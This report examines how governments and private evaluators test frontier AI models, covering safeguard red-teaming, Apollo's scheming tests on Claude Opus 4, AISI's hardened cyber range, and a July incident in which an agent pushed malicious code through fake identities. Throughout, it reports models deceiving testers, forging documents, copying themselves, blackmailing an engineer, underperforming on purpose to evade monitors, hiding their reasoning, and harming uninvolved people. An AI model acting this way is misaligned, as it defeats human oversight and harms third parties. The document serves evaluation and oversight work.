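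Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then try it against stronger defences. It also gave them the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on what the system should block. As they worked, the testers could see the classifiers' scores for their attempts, which showed how close a failed attack had come to succeeding, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that it failed.

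The testers found that the early classifiers sometimes missed harmful material that an attacker had disguised, and that text in a request could mislead the classifiers. Anthropic patched particular flaws and improved its detection. In one case it decided a patch wouldn't be enough and restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. When it published its account, it was still using another successful attack to improve its defences.

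OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate projects. In one, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI had access to unreleased safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models and the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

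AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the monitors, and others concerned gaps in OpenAI's product configuration that let harmful content pass without triggering moderation. OpenAI corrected the configuration, fixed problems in how it enforced its policies and further trained some of its classifiers.

CAISI's project concerned the security of ChatGPT Agent's users. Early access helped its team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released product. It found two new flaws that could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first the testers thought the product's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they found a way past them that worked about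 half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of their report.

### What continuing access added

The ChatGPT Agent case is probably the best evidence for continuing access. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it might have told OpenAI that the two flaws were harmless, but it had time to look again and found that they were not. The team did this work when people were already using the product, so early access may have helped it find the problem sooner but did not get the problem fixed before launch.

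Repeated testing also gave officials direct evidence of whether a fix had worked. The procedure the institutes published in 2024 ended with a report on one version, but in 2025 the testers attacked a prototype, the company strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. As the prototypes approached the finished product, officials had to make fewer assumptions about what had changed since their last test.

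According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. By the end, developing an attack that worked across many requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably get an ordinary attacker banned. AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off bans for its accounts. This exemption and AISI's inside knowledge helped it find some failures that a malicious user would have had much more trouble finding. Testing this way is good for finding flaws, but the number found overstates what an ordinary attacker could do.

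Both companies wrote mainly about safeguards, and neither published capability scores from this work. Closer access could also help with the question the British could not answer about o1, but the two accounts do not show how much officials learned about the most these models could do.

The public also got weaker evidence in 2025 than in 2024, although officials probably knew more. The governments themselves had published task counts, margins of error and a long list of limitations in 2024, but in 2025 the companies chose what to describe. The only success rate either company gave for an attack was the one for ChatGPT Agent. The AI Security Institute published only a short statement and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The American statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), was similar. Some secrecy is reasonable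 when the subject is how to defeat safeguards against biological weapons.

OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". Its examples support this for finding and fixing weaknesses. A single test with fixed tasks is still useful for comparing models from different companies, which is difficult when testers adapt their methods to each company's defences.

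### The agreements in 2026

The American agreements continued after the change of government, but by May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that cover research and tests both before and after release. NIST says that experts from across the government regularly give feedback through a task force on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

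Meta had taken part in the Bletchley meeting but was still outside the American arrangement in June 2026. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was pressing Meta to join the voluntary review, to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models.

Britain's institute added Microsoft in 2026, but its access to Anthropic's models became less certain. In September, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* contrasts this with the access Anthropic had described a year earlier.

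## Claude Opus 4: when the version tested was not the version released

The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that officials tested in 2024 was close to the one released to the public. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on May 22, 2025, changed more between an outside test and its release. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot, and Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) included this advice and the company's explanation. Apollo later tested the released model too, so outsiders can see which findings from the snapshot still held.

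Apollo is a private evaluator that Anthropic was free to ignore, but the case bears on governments because officials often test under similar conditions. Apollo had a version that Anthropic was still changing, and didn't know how the company had trained the model or what protections it would have at release. The British and American institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, for risks from weapons, hacking and autonomy. Anthropic said only that they tested "the new Claude Opus 4 model", which could mean a snapshot or the finished product.

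### The test and the advice

Apollo tested for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of developers or users. Its tests give the model a job at an imaginary company and a chance to achieve a goal through deception. For example, the model may discover that the company is about to replace it with a system that has a different aim, and that it can copy its own weights to the server meant for its successor. In another test, the model learns that the company will remove some of its abilities if it scores high, and Apollo checks whether it then deliberately does badly.

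Apollo varied how strongly its instructions pushed the model toward a goal. The "strong goal nudge" instructions gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered, while the "no nudge" instructions gave only the goal. In the underperformance test, Apollo also tried giving no goal at all, so that any scheming had to come from something the model had learned in training. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* calls this last setting the only one that cleanly measures propensity. In the other settings, even one instance of scheming shows that the model can work out that scheming would help, but the rate of scheming depends on both ability and inclination.

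The early Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. Even without a nudge, it schemed at least occasionally in almost all the tests, and it sometimes kept up the deception when testers asked about it afterwards. In the most extreme run, it forged a legally binding promise to adopt an animal welfare plan, with signatures from regulators. It also drafted a press release, hid copies of the system it was trying to preserve and wrote programs to restore its files if anyone deleted them. These efforts would probably have failed even in this simple setting, partly because the model set up one of the programs incorrectly.

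Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed, and found it less able than two earlier Sonnet models to sabotage other AI systems. It still advised against deploying the snapshot, inside or outside Anthropic, because the model deceived so often when deception was useful. The summary Anthropic published contained no rates, so readers could not tell how often the model deceived.

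### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic did not dispute the findings, which largely matched what its own staff had seen. It thought the main cause was that the early snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model at the start of each interaction. In simulations, Anthropic's testers had got early versions to shop for weapons-grade nuclear material and to give advice on attacking infrastructure.

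While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained the model without the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and also changed the training in several other ways, because it didn't think the omission was the only cause. In one of Anthropic's tests, the system prompt told the model to run a medical advice app and help sell sham treatments. Early snapshots almost always went along with such prompts, while the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

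Anthropic also had doubts about the tests, because most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue its goal "at any cost", none resembled a normal assistant's instructions, and the companies had names like "SocialMedia Co." These are good reasons not to read the test rates as rates of deception in ordinary use. But they don't explain why the snapshot did so much worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an increase Anthropic called highly concerning.

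Some other faults remained in the released model. If Opus 4 believed it had already started copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added a targeted remedy only very late, so the final model still largely behaved this way. Anthropic thought its security was good enough to stop a model of this ability from escaping. In a fictional scenario where the model could either blackmail an engineer or accept being replaced, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values.

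### Apollo's test of the released model

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had no Apollo test results for the final version. It relied on its own audit, which included similar scenarios, and believed the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final evaluation. The same person thought other companies were far worse, neither admitting such risks nor doing much about them.

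Apollo published its comparison on June 19, four weeks after the release. It pooled the results of seven tasks:

| Setting | Change from snapshot to released model | Tasks on which the released model did better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge or no goal | Scheming rate roughly halved | 5 better, 1 worse |
| Strong goal nudge | No significant change | 4 better, 3 worse |

Even after halving, the rate without a nudge was higher than that of any Sonnet model Apollo had tested. Anthropic was therefore somewhat too optimistic in believing that the final model was in line with others, at least if "others" means its own earlier models.

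The pattern also does not fully fit Anthropic's explanation. If the problem had mainly been that the model was too obedient to system prompts, the repairs should have helped most where the prompts were most forceful, but Apollo found no significant change there. This may be because the missing data taught the model to resist openly harmful instructions, while many of Apollo's goals, such as promoting renewable energy, were harmless. Anthropic had said that its explanation covered the findings "largely but not entirely".

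The snapshot was a poor guide to how often the released model would scheme unprompted, but a good guide to whether it could.

Apollo was no longer sure that its advice had been right. It thought it might have been overly cautious, and that people had sometimes misunderstood what it meant as a "soft recommendation". In the more precise wording it proposed, it would have warned that ordinary users were likely to experience some deception, and recommended that Anthropic find the cause of the scheming and do more safety training before deploying the model. Government testers could also set conditions, since one such as "find the cause first" still applies to the next version, while a flat verdict on a snapshot is out of date as soon as the company changes the model.

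Each side also lacked information that the other had. Anthropic (2025) disclosed in a later report on sabotage risk that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests. Keeping tests secret makes sense, since a developer that knows them might train on them, even by accident. But the developer then can't rerun the tests on its final version. A government that uses classified tests has the same problem, so its own testers have to test the final version themselves.

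### Alarm about a repaired fault, comfort about a stronger model

Apollo's alarming advice was partly out of date by the time the public read it. Testers can also make the opposite error and be reassured by a snapshot that the company then makes more capable or worse behaved. For example, the released Opus 4 did worse than the snapshot on three of the seven tasks with a strong nudge. Someone who had tested the snapshot on only those three would have been too optimistic, although differences on single tasks may be partly chance. The early o1 that the British and American institutes tested in 2024 could have misled them similarly, since its trouble with tools probably lowered its scores.

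A falsely reassuring test result is harder to correct than a falsely alarming one. A developer that thinks an alarming result is out of date has every reason to say so and pay for another test, but neither the developer nor the officials have much reason to test again after a reassuring result.

When assessing capabilities, Anthropic partly addressed this problem by testing several snapshots of Opus 4, with and without safety training, as well as the final candidates. It found that some snapshots were better at hacking and others at weapons-related tasks, and it based its decision on the scores from all of them. This is a cautious approach, because the released model may not have every snapshot's strengths. A government with one snapshot can't do the same by itself, but Anthropic said that the British and American institutes would receive a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report.

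Taking the worst result works less well for measuring propensity. The earliest snapshots of Opus 4 were often incoherent, and when asked about their goals, they named anything from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation. A developer that counted these results against the final model would learn very little about it.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Outside testers now describe more precisely which version they had. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the work it did for each system card, and METR has published its own accounts. The clearest descriptions concern these private testers:

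| Model | Tester | Version tested before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo | A checkpoint; Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Apollo | Near-final checkpoint |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | Apollo | Near-final checkpoint |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Apollo | "Representative final checkpoint", compared with earlier ones |
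| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |

Over a few months, OpenAI's testers got access to versions closer to the finished model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also had the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting it up with OpenAI's coding software. The "railfree" version was presumably one with the guardrails off. With both versions, METR could study the model's ability and the behaviour of a version very close to the product. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

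Even when evaluators test the final checkpoint, the developer can later release a different version under the same name. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a sister model, Luna, under the same names, while keeping the July versions in its coding and work products. After that, METR's June results described a different version of Sol from the one many people were using.

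METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, for 10 business days, half the time the European code sets for most evaluations. It used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to judge the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) then cited external testing as consistent with Anthropic's own finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. That is a fair but narrow use of the evidence, which does not cover hacking or weapons.

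The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, includes a METR report on Mythos's capabilities (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so METR's findings also apply to Fable if someone gets past its protections.

Some of these documents cover government testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes CAISI's biology and hacking tests and AISI's hacking tests. Its card for GPT-5.6 covers AISI's work on alignment and on how easily overseers can monitor the model. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of the tests of that model. Anthropic announced Opus 5.5 soon after that exclusion and gave two private organizations,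 Frontier Design and METR, as examples of outside testers.

Even when testers have the exact version that the public will use, a low score may mean that the model deliberately underperformed. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the model could do this in evaluations without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

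### Early or final

The main argument for sharing early versions is that the company can still change the model. Anthropic fixed the obedience to harmful prompts because it found the problem during training, but it mostly failed to fix the continued escape attempts because it acted too late. Anthropic later reported that early alignment tests had influenced how much safety training it did and how strongly that training emphasised system prompts. Apollo's contribution is less clear. Anthropic had seen most of the same problems itself and would probably have fixed them anyway, but an outside team using different methods confirmed that they were serious.

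Some may prefer to test only the final version because it is the one that will affect the public. A fault in an early version can also hide others. *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that testers may blame a severe problem, such as obedience to harmful prompts, for behaviour that has another cause. The author worried that Apollo's test had left blind spots for this reason, and thought that a second outside assessment would have been nearly as valuable as the first.

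Fortune (2025) specified that Apollo had advised against deploying "an early version" of Opus 4, but a reader could easily take that as a warning about the released model. If developers expect headlines about faults they have already fixed, they may share their models later or publish less of what testers tell them. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing Apollo's advice.

Testing the final product is also difficult, especially without the company's help. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate it. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the strongest model or a lesser one under the same name. On one coding benchmark, the product fell back to a lesser model in every case. Tests of the final version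 can also miss problems. Some time after Opus 4's release, Anthropic found that in long conversations the model was more encouraging towards simulated users with serious delusions than initial tests had suggested.

Early access is therefore more useful for fixing a model, but testing the final version gives a better description of what is released. A government that wants to advise on a release should run the same tests on both versions to see what changed. Apollo did this before GPT-5.5's release, comparing the final checkpoint with earlier ones.

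Comparing a snapshot with the released model takes more runs than officials might expect. If the snapshot schemed in 20% of runs and the released model in 10%, a halving like the one Apollo found, testers would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At rates of 4% and 2%, they would need about 1,100 of each. If they reran only a few dozen tasks, they could easily miss a fault becoming half or twice as common.

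## Two British tests in 2026: a hardened network and an unplanned attack

A dozen runs can be enough when officials only want to know whether a model can do something. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that an OpenAI model had broken into its hardest practice network on all 12 attempts. Another of its hacking tests had gone wrong in July, when an Anthropic model with open internet access attacked a real software project. AISI then ran thousands of simulations to see how readily that model and others would do the same. It learned a lot about that model, but it couldn't tell whether newer ones behaved better because they were safer or because they had noticed the test.

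### From weakly defended networks to a hardened one

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent works alone over many steps towards a goal, such as finding protected data. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). About a month later, a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. An official who had seen only the April results would have underestimated the newer checkpoint, which had the same model name.

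AISI built its next ranges to be harder. It worked on one of them, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on cyber defence, helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on each computer, as Zorz explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

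AISI deliberately planted no route through this network because, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it wanted to test whether models could find and exploit a path on their own. The testers would have learned fairly little from a failure, since the network might have had no usable weakness. But a model that succeeded could not have memorised the solution, because AISI had never written one.

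Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. The task was to gain administrator control of the research systems, which a model proved by recovering a particular secret. AISI gave the models this objective and no other guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included for comparison, failed every time. The times and costs below come from Zorz.

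| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Sol's failures make the successes more informative because Sol was a capable hacker. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that by the summer Sol could nearly complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones. The Astra models had to do more than follow a known kind of route. AISI says they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

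Twelve runs are also enough for this question. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below 78%, its chance of succeeding 12 times in a row would have been less than about 5%. But all 12 attempts were on one network, so they can't show how the model would do on networks in general.

### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

Several conditions made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended or than a real one might be. The most problematic was a misconfigured router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have got past those machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked patches issued since September.

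Zero Energy also had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. A competent team might well notice an intruder who spends 15 hours in the network, but it would be less likely to notice the five-hour run.

Other differences from a real company are harder to weigh. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most organisations still use. Cloud services might have stopped the models, while careless users and old equipment might have let them in sooner. AISI also thinks better agent software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could have improved the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

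Even so, the successes are solid evidence that both models can find and exploit a route through a small, fairly well defended network that nobody is watching, though they don't show that AI can hack any company.

AISI tested the two models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI's public versions have. Thesis9 is right that the result doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company's network. Safeguards like these protect the public only while the most capable models stay on company servers. The Decoder reported that models with downloadable weights were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones. If that gap held for harder networks, people could be running a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra on their own machines, without its safeguards, by about spring 2027.

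The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its result, without waiting for a more realistic test. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks, expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. As fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* points out, none of the advice was new, but the NCSC wanted organisations to act on it faster. This is a sensible use of the evidence, because a company should patch faster even if the models would get into its own network only one time in ten.

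The government can't yet say how other developers' models compare. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later.

### The July attack

The July test was also meant to measure ability. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. Both choices were common practice, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

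On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Reviewers then found that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on July 25. AISI found no harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

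AISI had opened the connection itself, so this was not an escape. Nobody had told the agent to stay off the internet or to leave people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led it to believe, wrongly, that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. These mistakes probably made the behaviour more common, but they don't fully explain it, because the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

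AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share of runs with such actions at 9 of 43, or 21%. Sol's was 1 of 35, or 3%.

The runs were not independent, so the usual margin of error on the 21%, roughly 10% to 36%, does not apply. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 cases came from a single sustained line of activity. The nine runs may therefore reflect one bad idea that spread, and a repeat of the exercise could easily have produced two such runs or twenty.

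AISI said that the models it tested were not commercially available in that configuration. For Mythos 5, the difference may be smaller than this suggests. Anthropic offers the model by invitation for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers included in the public model, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Those customers have presumably agreed to use it on systems they are allowed to test, but in July the agent targeted a developer who had not agreed to be tested.

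### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had genuinely mistaken them for characters, better information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the technical report AISI published alongside Anthropic's assessment.

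An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the response to each action so that the model could not affect anyone. In separate copies of the same situation, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

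With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate stayed the same. Even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The drop to 3 in 25 suggests that a plain prohibition in the original prompt would have helped a good deal. The remaining rate is still alarming, because an operator would hope for something close to zero after such an instruction. Given the small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

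Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave arguments that don't hold up. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. All 15 of the bad arguments the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have let the model carry on. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they say their evidence is indirect because they don't know exactly how Anthropic trained the model.

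Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

### One hundred new scenarios

A replay shows what a model does when it is already in the middle of an attack. To learn how often models would start one, AISI generated 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. It then counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the challenge. Järviniemi and colleagues report these results:

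| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
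| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 was clearly not the only model to behave this way, but it was much the worst. When Anthropic released it in June, the company rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, while warning that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. That rating is hard to reconcile with AISI's scenarios, in which Mythos 5 went through with the attack more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone through with the attack more often if it had had more. Anthropic's tests also covered a much wider range of behaviour, so the two results could both be correct. But someone who had read only the June assessment would have had little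 reason to expect Mythos 5 to behave so badly in a hacking exercise.

The zeros in the table are also easy to misread. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly stopped because something blocked it, so it might have gone further on an easier target. In the replays, where an attack was already under way, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 both frequently continued it. Of the seven models in AISI's main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never did.

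In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek. AISI also found a large improvement, but its figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%. The two organisations used different scenarios and weren't counting quite the same thing. An official who wanted a single figure for how often Mythos 5.1 misbehaves would have to choose between two that differ by a factor of 100.

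AISI had run this kind of test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, as it reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives the rate in that first report as 29.2%, close to the later 32%. In this case, pre-release access did reveal a problem of propensity. Its seriousness is less clear, because in 89% of the later runs the model wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fake, which they were. It might act differently if it thought the people were real.

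AISI doesn't accept that as a reason to ignore the result. Mythos 5 had also said its targets were simulated, and in July it was wrong. OpenAI has found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real, models reason that they are in a simulation. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks nothing is real will also behave badly when it mistakes real work for a simulation.

### Better training or better test-spotting

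Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is, but a model that thinks its surroundings are fake without suspecting a test of its conduct may behave worse than it would in the real world. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of the simulated runs, although it identified the runs' purpose 45% of the time when AISI asked afterwards. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often and hardly ever attacked.

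AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic is apparently more confident that its training worked. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment, because that awareness rose so much at the same time, but AISI doesn't claim that the training failed. When Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's reasoning themselves, they found that suspecting a test generally led the model not to attack.

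Suppose Mythos 5.1 were as ready to attack as Mythos 5, which attacked in 60% of runs, but always held back when it suspected a test. To get the overall rate down to 0.3%, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. That seems unlikely, so training probably explains part of the drop. The newer models also tended to explain their restraint by saying that an attack would be harmful or against the rules, which is what better training should produce.

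It still isn't safe to rule out that the model suspected a test. Anthropic had already found with Mythos 5 that models don't always write down their suspicions, so the written reasoning could badly understate them. A model that suspects a test also has good reason to write that attacking would be wrong. The replays, in which Mythos 5.1 often went on with the attack, suggest that its training had not removed the tendency to attack.

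More runs of the same kind wouldn't settle this. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic, which would help if the models stopped detecting them. AISI also lacks details of Anthropic's training, which would let it check whether the company had changed something that should reduce this behaviour in particular.

### What a model can do and what it will do

AISI had good access for both investigations. It could switch off the cyber safeguards, and for the simulations it could also read the models' full reasoning. With that access it showed that two models can break into a hardened network, but it could not say how the newest Claude models would behave in a situation they believed was real. AISI had similarly said of earlier tests that finding out whether a model will misbehave is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

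The secret recovered on Zero Energy would have proved the same thing whatever the model believed about its surroundings. But good behaviour is easy to fake, or at least to produce for the wrong reason. The July attack was discovered because AISI was testing something else, and Mythos 5 apparently recognised the exercise as a hacking challenge.

Records of what models do outside designed tests of conduct could reduce the uncertainty. Anthropic describes searching its own records in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, then found a fourth that the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises and tests unrelated to hacking, found no others as serious. In all four incidents, a contractor's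 test was connected to the internet by mistake. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare when a model isn't in a hacking exercise with a live connection. But Anthropic ran the searches itself, partly with Claude, and government testers don't normally receive these records with a model.

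## The United States: a voluntary review whose rules are secret

The US government and AISI test models from the same companies, but the US government publishes much less about them. AISI's report on Zero Energy gave the number of runs and admitted that a misconfigured router had made the network easier to attack, so readers could decide how far to discount the result. Since August 2026, the US government has had a framework for its testing that only a few companies have read.

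### What the order allows

The framework comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which is public. Agencies had 60 days to develop the classified hacking benchmark and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director must consult CISA and White House officials before deciding which models reach that threshold. The framework would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus more infectious but was mediocre at hacking, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

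A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model. If the model qualifies, the government may have it for up to 30 days, which is about as long as the 20 business days in the European code and probably enough for a serious test. But the order sets no minimum and does not specify whether developers should supply a version without safeguards, so a company could technically take part by offering ordinary API access for a weekend. The order also does not specify what should happen if a test goes badly.

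An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days. Industry representatives argued that such a long review would slow product releases, and the signed order had the shorter period, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had the job of designing the scheme. NIST had only a consulting role, despite CAISI's experience of testing.

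No agency can block a release under the order. One clause provides that the relevant section can't be read to authorize a mandatory licence or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model. Another prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so a developer waiting for an answer can't sue under the order to get one.

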